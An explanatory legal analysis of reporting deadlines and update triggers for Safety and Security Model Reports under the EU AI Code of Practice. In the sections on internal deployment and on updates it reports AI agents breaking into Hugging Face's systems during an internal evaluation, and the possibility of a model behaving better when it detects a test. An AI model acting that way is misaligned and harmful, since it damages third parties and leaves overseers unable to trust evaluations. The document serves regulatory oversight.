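# When safety reports are due under the EU AI Code of Practice, and what "similarly safe" models are spared

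## The reporting duty and the rules around it

A Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) describes the most serious risks of a highly capable AI model and the developer's reasons for judging them acceptable. Developers send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. These models can handle many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. The commitment to send Model Reports is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. A company that signs the Code and relies on it to show compliance is called a Signatory.

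### Which models, and which duties

The Act has one set of rules for all general-purpose models and a stricter set for those that pose "systemic risk". *Article 55*, a page of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, defines this as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

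A model belongs to the stricter class if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also place a model there, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. In practice, classification often depends on computing power, because the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes high-impact capabilities once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of computer arithmetic). Providers, the Act's word for the companies that bring models to market, can contest the presumption. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. The Code's safety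 chapter uses the word "model" on its own only for models in this class.

Article 55 gives providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article sets no timetable apart from the line on incidents, and it does not mention a Model Report. The Code's safety chapter supplies these details.

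### What signing the Code does

Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies, academics and civil society. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides the safety chapter into ten commitments, each with numbered "Measures". The European Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, consider the Code an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

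The chapter's stated objectives include a reminder that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A Signatory could file every report on time and still breach Article 55 if the risk assessment behind the reports was poor. Under Article 55, providers may rely on the Code only until a European harmonised standard exists. Unlike the Code, that standard will give providers that follow it a formal presumption of conformity for whatever it covers.

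In September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, plus xAI, the developer of Grok, which had signed only the safety chapter. The total of 22 is lower than the "some 26" first signatories in Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), and the Commission's page has no explanation for the difference. The list also doesn't show how many of the 21 took on the safety chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that chapter is optional for providers that aren't developing a model with systemic risk and don't intend to, which probably describes many of the smaller firms.

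Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and neither it nor the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are on the list of signatories. Providers that have not signed must still meet all the obligations in Article 55 for their systemic-risk models on the EU market. They do not have to submit a Model Report under that name or meet the Code's deadlines, but they must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

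The AI Omnibus, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists its main effects as later deadlines, easier requirements for certain categories of business and new prohibitions. The later deadlines concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in regulated products, which are a separate category from models with systemic risk. The Commission's consolidated text flags every passage that the Omnibus changed, and it flags none in the articles on classification, information requests or fines. The Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act still had the original four duties in Article 55 in September 2026, and nothing in the published summaries suggests a change there.

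### The Framework, the assessments and the report

Signatories keep two main documents, the Framework and the Model Report. The Framework sets out how a Signatory assesses and mitigates systemic risk across all its models. The Signatory defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. For each risk, at least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The Signatory also describes the safeguards each tier requires, estimates when its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far, and assigns responsibility within the company. It reviews the Framework at least every 12 months. A Model Report normally covers one model and records the results of applying the Framework to it.

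The evidence in a Model Report comes from what Samwald and colleagues call a full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process, or full assessment. It has four steps:

1. The Signatory identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company must look for others as well.
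2. It analyses each risk. This means gathering background information, running state-of-the-art evaluations, working out how harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in its Framework. It has to leave a safety margin, for instance because testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do.
4. If the risks are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and begins again at the first step.

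A Signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It carries out a full assessment at least before placing the model on the market, and again when later events call for an updated report. It may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies.

Between full assessments, the company runs lighter-touch evaluations. These are quick checks, often automated, at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute, a date, or a widening of user access. They need not meet the standards for rigorous testing in Appendix 3 of the chapter. A worrying result should lead the company to look more closely or start a full assessment, but a lighter-touch evaluation does not by itself produce a Model Report. The AI Office will therefore learn less about a new release that gets only a quick check than about one that goes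 through the full four-step assessment.

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 require a long report. It first describes how the company built the model, what the model can do, how people use it, which versions are available, and what principles and system prompt govern its behaviour. The Signatory then justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, names the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explains who decided to proceed and with what outside input. Most of the report covers the assessment, with all relevant evaluation results, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out. A Signatory that treats the model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one must justify that claim here. The Signatory also describes its safety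 and security measures and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It attaches any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or explains why no outside evaluator took part. Finally, it tells the AI Office about anything in the model that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new architecture or a chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) that is harder for people to read. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

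### Who gets to read it

The AI Office receives the report unredacted, unless a national security law binding on the Signatory requires redactions. Officials must treat the report as confidential under Article 78 of the Act, which also protects trade secrets.

Signatories promise to publish a shortened version of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They need not publish a shortened version for a similarly safe or safer model. The public record therefore does not show which Model Reports the AI Office has received, when they arrived, or how often companies have claimed that a model is similarly safe. Some companies publish their own safety documents at release, but these are not the reports that the AI Office receives.

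### Enforcement

The duties in Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year, during which the AI Office used what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and expects to intensify them, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

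Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information, obtain access to a model to test it, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The procedural rules followed on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), access can extend to source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the Commission may ask a provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what its testers are doing. In urgent cases, if there is prima facie evidence of a breach, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

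*Article 101* of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The European Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act intentionally or negligently, or that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Breaching the Code is not itself a ground for a fine. A late Model Report still matters legally because it weakens the Signatory's claim to be meeting Article 55, and because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

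The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers before the AI Office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. A thorough Model Report would cover all of these subjects, at least in part.

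Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said they included some developers of the most advanced models, but not others with whom the Commission had already been in close dialogue. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) puts the total at more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv gave the same figure for questions about copyright, so probably fewer companies had to answer on safety, and that number is not public. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

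### How to read the vague phrases

Many of the Code's commitments are loosely worded. Signatories must update a report when its justification has been "materially undermined", and should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time". Companies under commercial pressure have an interest in reading these requirements narrowly.

In the chapter's recitals, the introductory clauses that guide its interpretation, Signatories accept that every commitment shall be "interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks", and that this purposive reading is particularly important because AI develops so quickly. Suppose a company learns that users have found an easy way around a key safeguard, and takes three months to update its report. Three months may be reasonable given the office's workload, but under that reading the company would have to justify the delay in light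 of the risk to people in the meantime.

A company that has made only a trivial change to its model can also appeal to the Code's aims, with some justification, to argue against more paperwork. Under another recital, the depth of assessment and reporting should be proportionate to the risk, and Signatories need not duplicate work that is still valid.

When the AI Office and a signatory disagree, the AI Office is in the stronger position at first. Signatories have agreed to read the chapter in line with any guidance it issues on the Act, and it chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which the companies set up to apply the Code consistently. If a dispute ends in a fine, the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision and can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

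## When the first report is due and which releases need one

Signatories must give the AI Office access to a model's first Model Report by the time they place the model on the EU market. Several other deadlines come earlier, and for a large model the first falls before the main training run starts.

### From notification to launch

The earliest deadline comes from the Act itself. Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of knowing that it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total number of operations before they start the large pre-training run, the long phase in which a model learns its general abilities from a great deal of data. They can do this because they have to set aside computing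 power for the run in advance. If the estimate is over the threshold, they should notify the Commission then, long before there is a finished model to test.

The notification can be brief. It gives the estimated computing power to two significant figures, which may be off by up to 30%, and explains how the company calculated it. The estimate covers pre-training, later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, but not safety testing or failed experiments. Suppose a company plans to use 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and thinks it is below the threshold. If it later plans to use another 3 × 10^24 for synthetic data and further training, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and the two weeks start when the company can foresee this. If the company contests the classification in its notification, its duties continue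 until the Commission accepts the argument.

Under the Code, a Signatory must confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever is earlier. A Framework is confirmed once it has all the approvals the company's own governance procedures require. For a company that notifies before pre-training, the four-week deadline will nearly always come first. The two-week deadline matters when notification comes late, for instance because extra training pushed a model over the threshold shortly before release. The AI Office gets unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of confirmation.

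A company that confirms its Framework early puts its criteria for acceptable risk on record before it knows how the model will perform. If it waits until two weeks before launch, it probably has most of its test results already. The benefit of confirming early is limited, because a Signatory can revise its Framework later, although it must record what it changed and why. For a company's second or third model, the Framework should already exist and may only need an update.

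The Signatory then completes the full assessment and writes the Model Report. Under Commitment 7, it must create the report before placing the model on the market. Measure 7.7 requires it to give the AI Office access to it by the time of placement, through either a secure channel the Office specifies or a public link.

The Code has no waiting period between the report and the launch, so a company can meet the deadline by sending its report a minute before it opens the model to customers. The AI Office receives the company's reasons for going ahead at about the time of the launch, and it does not approve the model. Officials may know a good deal by then, since the European Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" during training, but how much depends on what the company chose to share.

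Some models do not fit this sequence. A model already on the market can cross the threshold through further training, or the Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk. The provider's duties under the Act then apply from the moment of classification, or from when the Commission informs it of the designation. The Code ties the deadline for a first report to the model's placement on the market, which has already happened, and gives no substitute date. A Signatory would do well to agree on one with the AI Office quickly.

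### The delay of up to 15 business days

A Signatory may launch a model and send the full report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith and the Signatory sends an Interim Model Report without delay. Measure 7.7 allows this delay "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model".

The Code does not specify how the good-faith condition works in practice, including whether a company has to ask in advance, how the Office makes its view known, or what happens if the Office says nothing. A company that has kept officials informed throughout training can probably rely on the delay, but one that has missed earlier deadlines risks the Office deciding that it was not acting in good faith, which would make its report late from the day of the launch.

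"Without delay" has no fixed time limit either. The full report would otherwise have been due at launch, so the safe course is to send the interim report at launch too. If a company waited a week, people would be using the model before the AI Office had received any report on it.

The interim report only has to give the company's reasons for going ahead (Measure 7.2) and any changes to the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5). Until the full report arrives, the AI Office may not have a description of the model and its versions (Measure 7.1), test results or an account of the safeguards (Measure 7.3), or reports from outside evaluators (Measure 7.4).

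Officials can follow the company's argument during these three weeks, but they have little to check it against. They have even less when a company claims its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one, because the justification for that claim is part of Measure 7.3 and arrives only with the full report. The Commission can use its formal powers to request documents sooner, but that also takes time.

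Only the report can be delayed. A Signatory must finish the full assessment before launch in every case, so a company still running decisive tests in the second week after launch has broken its commitment. It is less clear whether the report must also be finished by launch. The delay is more likely meant to give a company that has finished its tests three weeks to write them up. Read strictly, Commitment 7 requires a complete report before the model is placed on the market, so that only the delivery can wait. But a company with a complete report could simply send it, and an interim version would then have little use.

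The same allowance covers updated reports, which are normally due within five business days of the company confirming the update. With the full delay, the report could arrive 20 business days after confirmation.

### A worked calendar

Suppose a Signatory places a new model on the EU market on Monday 1 February 2027 and uses the whole delay.

| Date | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| Monday 18 January | The Signatory has confirmed its Framework |
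| Monday 25 January | The AI Office has access to the Framework, if the Signatory confirmed it on the 18th |
| Monday 1 February | The full assessment is complete, the model goes on the market and the interim report goes to the AI Office |
| Monday 22 February | The AI Office has the full Model Report |

Without the delay, the full report is due on 1 February and there is no interim report.

The 18 January date applies only if the company notified the Commission after 21 December 2026. If it notified on 7 September, before pre-training, it had to confirm the Framework by 5 October. The 15 business days start on 2 February and end on 22 February, assuming no public holidays. The Code does not define a business day, so an American company might leave out Presidents' Day on 15 February and arrive at the 23rd. The AI Office will be at work on 15 February, so the 22nd is safer.

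### What counts as placing on the market

The Act defines "placing on the market" as the first time a provider supplies a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Most launches are easy to classify. The European Commission's examples include access through an API or a cloud service, a public download, a chatbot on a website, a mobile app, and a copy installed on a customer's own machines.

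The definition sets no minimum number of users and does not require the model to be open to the public. *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, a guide from the law firm Weil, describes the test as making the model available to others in the EU, "not necessarily selling it". A release to a few selected partners therefore counts if at least one of them receives the model in the EU as part of the developer's business. The Code lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure, but a company that does this has still placed its model on the market.

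Only the first supply counts as placing a model on the market. If a company starts with five European partners and opens the model to everyone six months later, its first report is due when the partners get access. The company may need to update that report for the wider release, because the release changes how people use the model, but it does not have to file a new one.

The first supply must also be in the EU. A company that launches in the United States in March and in Europe in June must submit its first Model Report in June. The report is due earlier if a customer, such as an American software firm, builds the model into a product and sells that product in Europe before June. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market from that moment, and the developer to be its provider. The developer can avoid this only by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal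 way". If the software firm then sells in Europe anyway, it becomes the provider, and it must submit a Model Report only if it has signed the Code.

### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use their strongest models themselves before anyone else can. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, reports that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its public release. It also cites an estimate by the testing organisation METR that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. If internal use does not count as placing a model on the market, the AI Office may have no Model Report during that time.

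The strongest argument against counting a company's own use of a model comes from the wording of Article 2. The Act applies to companies that place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service, and putting a system into service can include a company's own use. For general-purpose *models*, the article mentions only placing on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research points to a further exemption in Article 2(8) for research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service.

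Pistillo considers two ways around these provisions. One is to read "making available" broadly enough to include supply to the company's own staff, though this would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The other, which he finds more persuasive, relies on recital 97 of the Act, under which a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be considered to have placed the model on the market. Engineers rarely use a model without a coding agent or some other tool, and such a tool is an AI system.

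The same recital exempts models used in purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. The European Commission's examples of placing on the market include the reverse case, where a model is used in internal processes that are essential for such a product or service or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

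Some cases are then fairly clear. A model that sorts job applications for a developer's Dublin office affects people's rights, and a model that answers customers' questions may well be essential to the service. A model that helps to build its successor is harder to place. The company can argue that its engineers would manage without it and that the successor is not yet a product. The AI Office can reply that a model that writes much of the code for the company's products has become essential to them. It is also unclear what "on the Union market" means for a model used only by staff in California. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not override its articles, so a court could still decide the matter on the wording of Article 2.

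The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said in its technical report that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act.

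That warning seems right, but it does not create a clear duty to file a report. A Signatory that uses a model only internally has a reasonable legal argument for not sending a Model Report. It has still committed to assessing risks throughout the model's life, including before release. If it later places the model on the market, the first report must describe how the company has used it, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

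### The case of Mythos 5

Anthropic's Mythos 5 shows why the location of the first users matters. In April 2026, before Mythos 5 was public, Anthropic was discussing its cyber security models with the Commission. They were not yet available in the EU, according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that under the Code Anthropic had to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not" be offered in Europe. He did not say that a Model Report is due for a model that never reaches the EU.

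Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that at the end of May, Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco to learn more about Mythos and ask Anthropic to make it available to the EU. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June to a limited number of approved partners. Later that month, it got clearance to restore access for some US organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026).

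Whether Anthropic had to send the AI Office a Model Report in June depends on who those partners were. If any of them received the model in the EU on commercial terms, Anthropic had placed it on the market, and the report was due that day or, with the full delay, three working weeks later. If all of them were outside the EU and none built the model into a product for European customers, their access did not make a report due. The only remaining ground for requiring one would then be Anthropic's own use of the model, and it is uncertain whether internal use is enough. The press reports do not establish where the partners were, and the public record does not show whether Anthropic filed a Model Report for Mythos 5 or thought it had to.

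In September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) measured the wait from the model's release to selected partners, but this wait was not a missed deadline under the Code. The Code sets a deadline for sending a Model Report to the AI Office, whereas ENISA, a separate body, obtained the model itself for testing, after what Regnier called "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) adds that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic could have sent a Model Report in June without giving ENISA access, and giving ENISA access does not in itself make a report due. ENISA's access probably does not place Mythos 5 on the market either, since lending a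 model to a public agency for testing is hard to describe as a commercial activity.

Anthropic has also released Mythos 5.1, a restricted version with different safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which version ENISA is testing, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The reporting duty depends on whether a release like 5.1 is a new model or a new version of an old one.

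### New models and new versions

Samwald and colleagues answer only part of this question. Under their glossary, one model may have many versions, such as those fine-tuned for different purposes, connected to different tools or fitted with different safeguards. When a Signatory assesses a model's risks, it must consider all the versions that together create those risks, including the most advanced versions, any of those with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. The glossary does not specify how far a version can differ from the original before it becomes another model.

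The Commission's guidelines fill the gap by defining a model's life broadly. It begins with the large pre-training run, and anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model's life "rather than giving rise to new models". The Commission chose this approach because companies now develop models through so many linked steps that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

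Suppose a company releases version 5.0 of its model in February, 5.1 in April and 5.2 in July, all further trained from the same base. In November it releases 6.0, which comes from a new pre-training run. Under the guidelines, the company has placed two models on the market, 5.0 and 6.0, and owes a first report for each. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 are covered by the report for 5.0, which may need an update if the changes are material enough to undermine its justification. The version number has no legal weight. If 5.2 came from a new pre-training run, it would need its own report, and a 6.0 built on the old base would not. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a release needs its own report, because companies do not always disclose whether it has a new base.

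Whether a major upgrade counts as a new model or a new version may make little difference, since the company would have to repeat the full assessment either way. The distinction matters more for changes the company considers minor. A new model always needs a report, whatever the company thinks of its risks. For a new version, the company first judges whether the change is material, and if it decides the change is not, the AI Office may receive nothing at that point.

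Lawyers disagree about whether further development by the original provider can create a new model under the guidelines. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says it never does. Technology's Legal Edge is more cautious and advises providers to consider whether a significant change has produced a new model. Its lawyers have seen fine-tuning with little data and computing power quickly alter what a model can do. But their examples involve organisations that fine-tuned other developers' models, and the Commission has a separate rule for such cases. The guidelines plainly support Orrick's reading for original providers.

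The guidelines do not bind providers, however, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Recital 97 of the Act refers to models being modified or fine-tuned "into new models", without limiting this to changes made by outsiders. For now, a Signatory can safely follow the Commission's reading, because the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on that reading.

An outside company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a change significant if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 2 × 10^25. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff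 for a model with systemic risk is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that exceeds the cutoff must notify the Commission, and if it is a Signatory, it must also submit a first Model Report when it places the modified model on the market.

Smaller models made from larger ones are the least certain case. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, produces a version of the same model. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. If the smaller model had a large pre-training run of its own, it seems to count as a new model. It may also not need a report, because the provider does not have to count the computing power used to train the larger model. The smaller model could therefore fall below 10^25 operations and outside the safety chapter, unless the Commission designated it or its capabilities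 matched those of the most advanced models.

### Older models and shared reports

For models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, a Signatory relying on the Code in practice needs to have a first report ready by 2 August 2027, when the grace period for these models ends, rather than at the original launch. A model that leaves the market before then will presumably never need one.

Because a model is defined broadly, this period also covers later versions of older models. The European Commission says it applies to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". If a company launched a model in June 2025 and released a much improved version in the autumn of 2026, the new version is still part of the older model, so the company can wait until August 2027 to report on it. A competitor that launched an equally capable model from a new base had to report at launch. A new pre-training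 run ends the advantage, and no new model that entered the market after 1 August 2025 can benefit. Until August 2027, developers have a legal reason to keep building on an old base, and the AI Office may have no Model Report on some widely used versions.

Signatories may cover several models in a single report if the assessment and safeguards for one model "cannot be understood without reference to" the others. This could apply to a large model and a smaller one distilled from it, if the company tested them together and gave them the same safeguards. Releasing two models on the same day is not enough. The AI Office must still receive a shared report by the time the first of the models reaches the market, unless the company uses the delay. A company that does not meet the condition for a shared report may still refer in one report to information it has already given the AI Office in another.

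## When an existing report must be updated

After launch, developers usually train a model further, connect it to new tools and learn how people use it, while outsiders look for ways to misuse it. A Model Report that was accurate at launch can be out of date within weeks. Under Measure 7.6 of the safety chapter, a Signatory must update the report when something has seriously weakened its case for accepting the model's risks. For its most capable models, it must also send an update every six months, with some exceptions, even if nothing has gone wrong.

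Both kinds of update require a new full assessment. The updated report covers the same topics as the first and adds a changelog, which records how and why the report changed, with a version number and a date.

### The test for an update

Under the text by Samwald and colleagues, a Signatory must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the model's systemic risks has been "materially undermined."

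The standard seems to be objective. Managers' sincere confidence in their model does not excuse the company from updating its report if the evidence would worry a careful outsider. The company also cannot wait for proof, since grounds for belief are enough to require an update.

New evidence can undermine a report's justification without refuting it. Suppose a company accepts the hacking risk from version 5.0 of its model because the model completes only 20% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. The company's next risk tier begins at 50%, and it has promised to stay below 35% to leave a safety margin. If a better prompting technique raises the score to 33%, the model is still within the limit and the risk may still be acceptable. But the report relied on the wide gap between 20% and 35%, and most of that gap has disappeared. The company should update the report, even if it reaches the same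 conclusion.

If the risk is no longer acceptable, or the company can foresee that it will soon become unacceptable, the company must do more than write a new report. Measure 4.2 requires it to add safeguards, reassess the model, and restrict or withdraw the model where necessary. A change that only makes the model safer does not trigger an update, because it does not undermine the justification.

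A company could also undermine a justification by changing its own standards. In July 2026, the Signatory Taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which would let a company consider releasing a riskier model if competitors had begun to release unsafe ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office told the meeting that companies could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate evidence and procedures. If a Signatory relied on one for a model already on the market, its existing report would no longer give its current reason for accepting the risk. The chapter does not mention this case, but its list of grounds for an update is not exhaustive.

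### The five examples in the text

The clearest ground for an update is that one of the conditions the company listed in its report as defeating its justification has occurred. For example, a company might write that its justification depends on a filter that blocks requests for help with malware, and would fail if someone published a reliable way around the filter. Once such a method appears on a public forum, the company has to update its report.

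Another ground for an update is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). The chapter mentions further training, access to additional tools and more inference compute, which is the computing power a model uses while it works on a request. Extra tools and compute can change what a model can do without further training, and users might see no new version number. For example, a company might test its model as a chatbot and then give it a web browser and a command line. It might also let the model work on a problem for ten hours instead of ten minutes, and the model may then finish hacking tasks that it used to abandon.

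Grounds for an update can also arise when people use the model differently or build it into different products. For example, a large customer might use a model to run maintenance at power stations when its developer assessed it mainly as an office assistant, or the developer might give vetted biology laboratories a less restricted version. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that evaluations have mostly covered standard releases, with less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes like the one for laboratories, although these may materially change a model's biological risks.

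The provisions on tools and new uses partly answer a broader criticism of the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act tacitly assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that this is a poor assumption for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Code does not make that assumption, but it relies on developers to find out what their customers have built.

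Serious incidents and near misses are also grounds for an update, as with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI attributed it to agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, which had behaved in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market under a Model Report, OpenAI had grounds to update that report, though the unreleased model may have had no report to update.

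Other developers may also have had grounds, because the example covers incidents involving a "similar model", meaning any general-purpose model that the Signatory assumes, from the information available to it, has materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. A rival whose model was about as good at hacking should have checked whether its own test environment would have contained the agents.

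A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If Hugging Face's defences had stopped the agents, the attempt would still have been a ground for updating the report. The Code's separate deadlines for incident reports apply only to serious incidents, so an update may be the only routine way for the AI Office to learn of a near miss. Some actual incidents may also fall outside the incident rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July break-in was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. It adds that OpenAI did inform the AI Office about the July break-in.

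The last example concerns the quality of the assessment. Researchers might publish a testing method that draws out abilities the company's own testers missed. They might also find that the model behaves better when it detects a test, which would make its good results a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The company then has grounds to update its report, even though neither the model nor its use has changed.

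The list is strict if taken literally. It gives a material change in capabilities as an example of grounds for an update, so a company should not be able to admit that a change is material and then deny that it affects the justification. The literal reading probably goes too far for incidents, since any near miss at any competitor with a similar model would require a new full assessment. The chapter's parallel rule on Frameworks covers only incidents "likely to indicate" unacceptable risks, but Measure 7.6 has no such limit. Companies will presumably read a limit into Measure 7.6, and the recital on proportionality supports doing so. A company that does this should at least write down why the incident does not affect its own model.

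### New evidence and deliberate changes

The deadline for finishing an update depends on what prompted it. When the cause is new evidence, such as an incident or a better test, the company should finish the update within a "reasonable" time after it learns of the problem. The chapter sets no specific time limit.

Other time limits in the chapter give a rough idea of what is reasonable. A Signatory must send the AI Office a first incident report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days for a death. Those reports mainly describe what happened, whereas an updated Model Report needs a full assessment. Appendix 3 suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. A company that has to run new tests could therefore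 reasonably take four weeks to run them, plus time for analysis and approval. A company that only has to review existing results would find it hard to defend a delay that long.

If a company deliberately changes its model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before making the changed model available on the market. This stricter timing is reasonable because a company can choose when to release a new version but can't control when someone publishes a way around its safeguards.

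Some cases involve both new evidence and a deliberate change. Suppose a company discovers that users can bypass a safeguard and writes a fix within a day. The fix is a deliberate change to the model, but the discovery triggered the report update. On the better reading, the company can release the fix immediately and finish the report afterwards. Otherwise the model would stay exposed while the company completed a full assessment. The fix would need its own assessment before release only if it created a material new risk.

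The chapter also lists more tools and more computing power as ways in which a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances can change, so a company would have a weak argument that they change only its product and not the model. If a customer connects the model to their own tools, however, the developer has not deliberately changed anything and has a reasonable time to update the report.

The stricter deadline also does not apply to changes that stay inside the company. Suppose a developer lets its own copy of a released model run experiments without supervision. This could be grounds for an update, because the chapter counts the Signatory's own use as use of the model. But the developer can start the experiments before finishing the update, because it has not made the change available on the market.

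### When the AI Office sees the update

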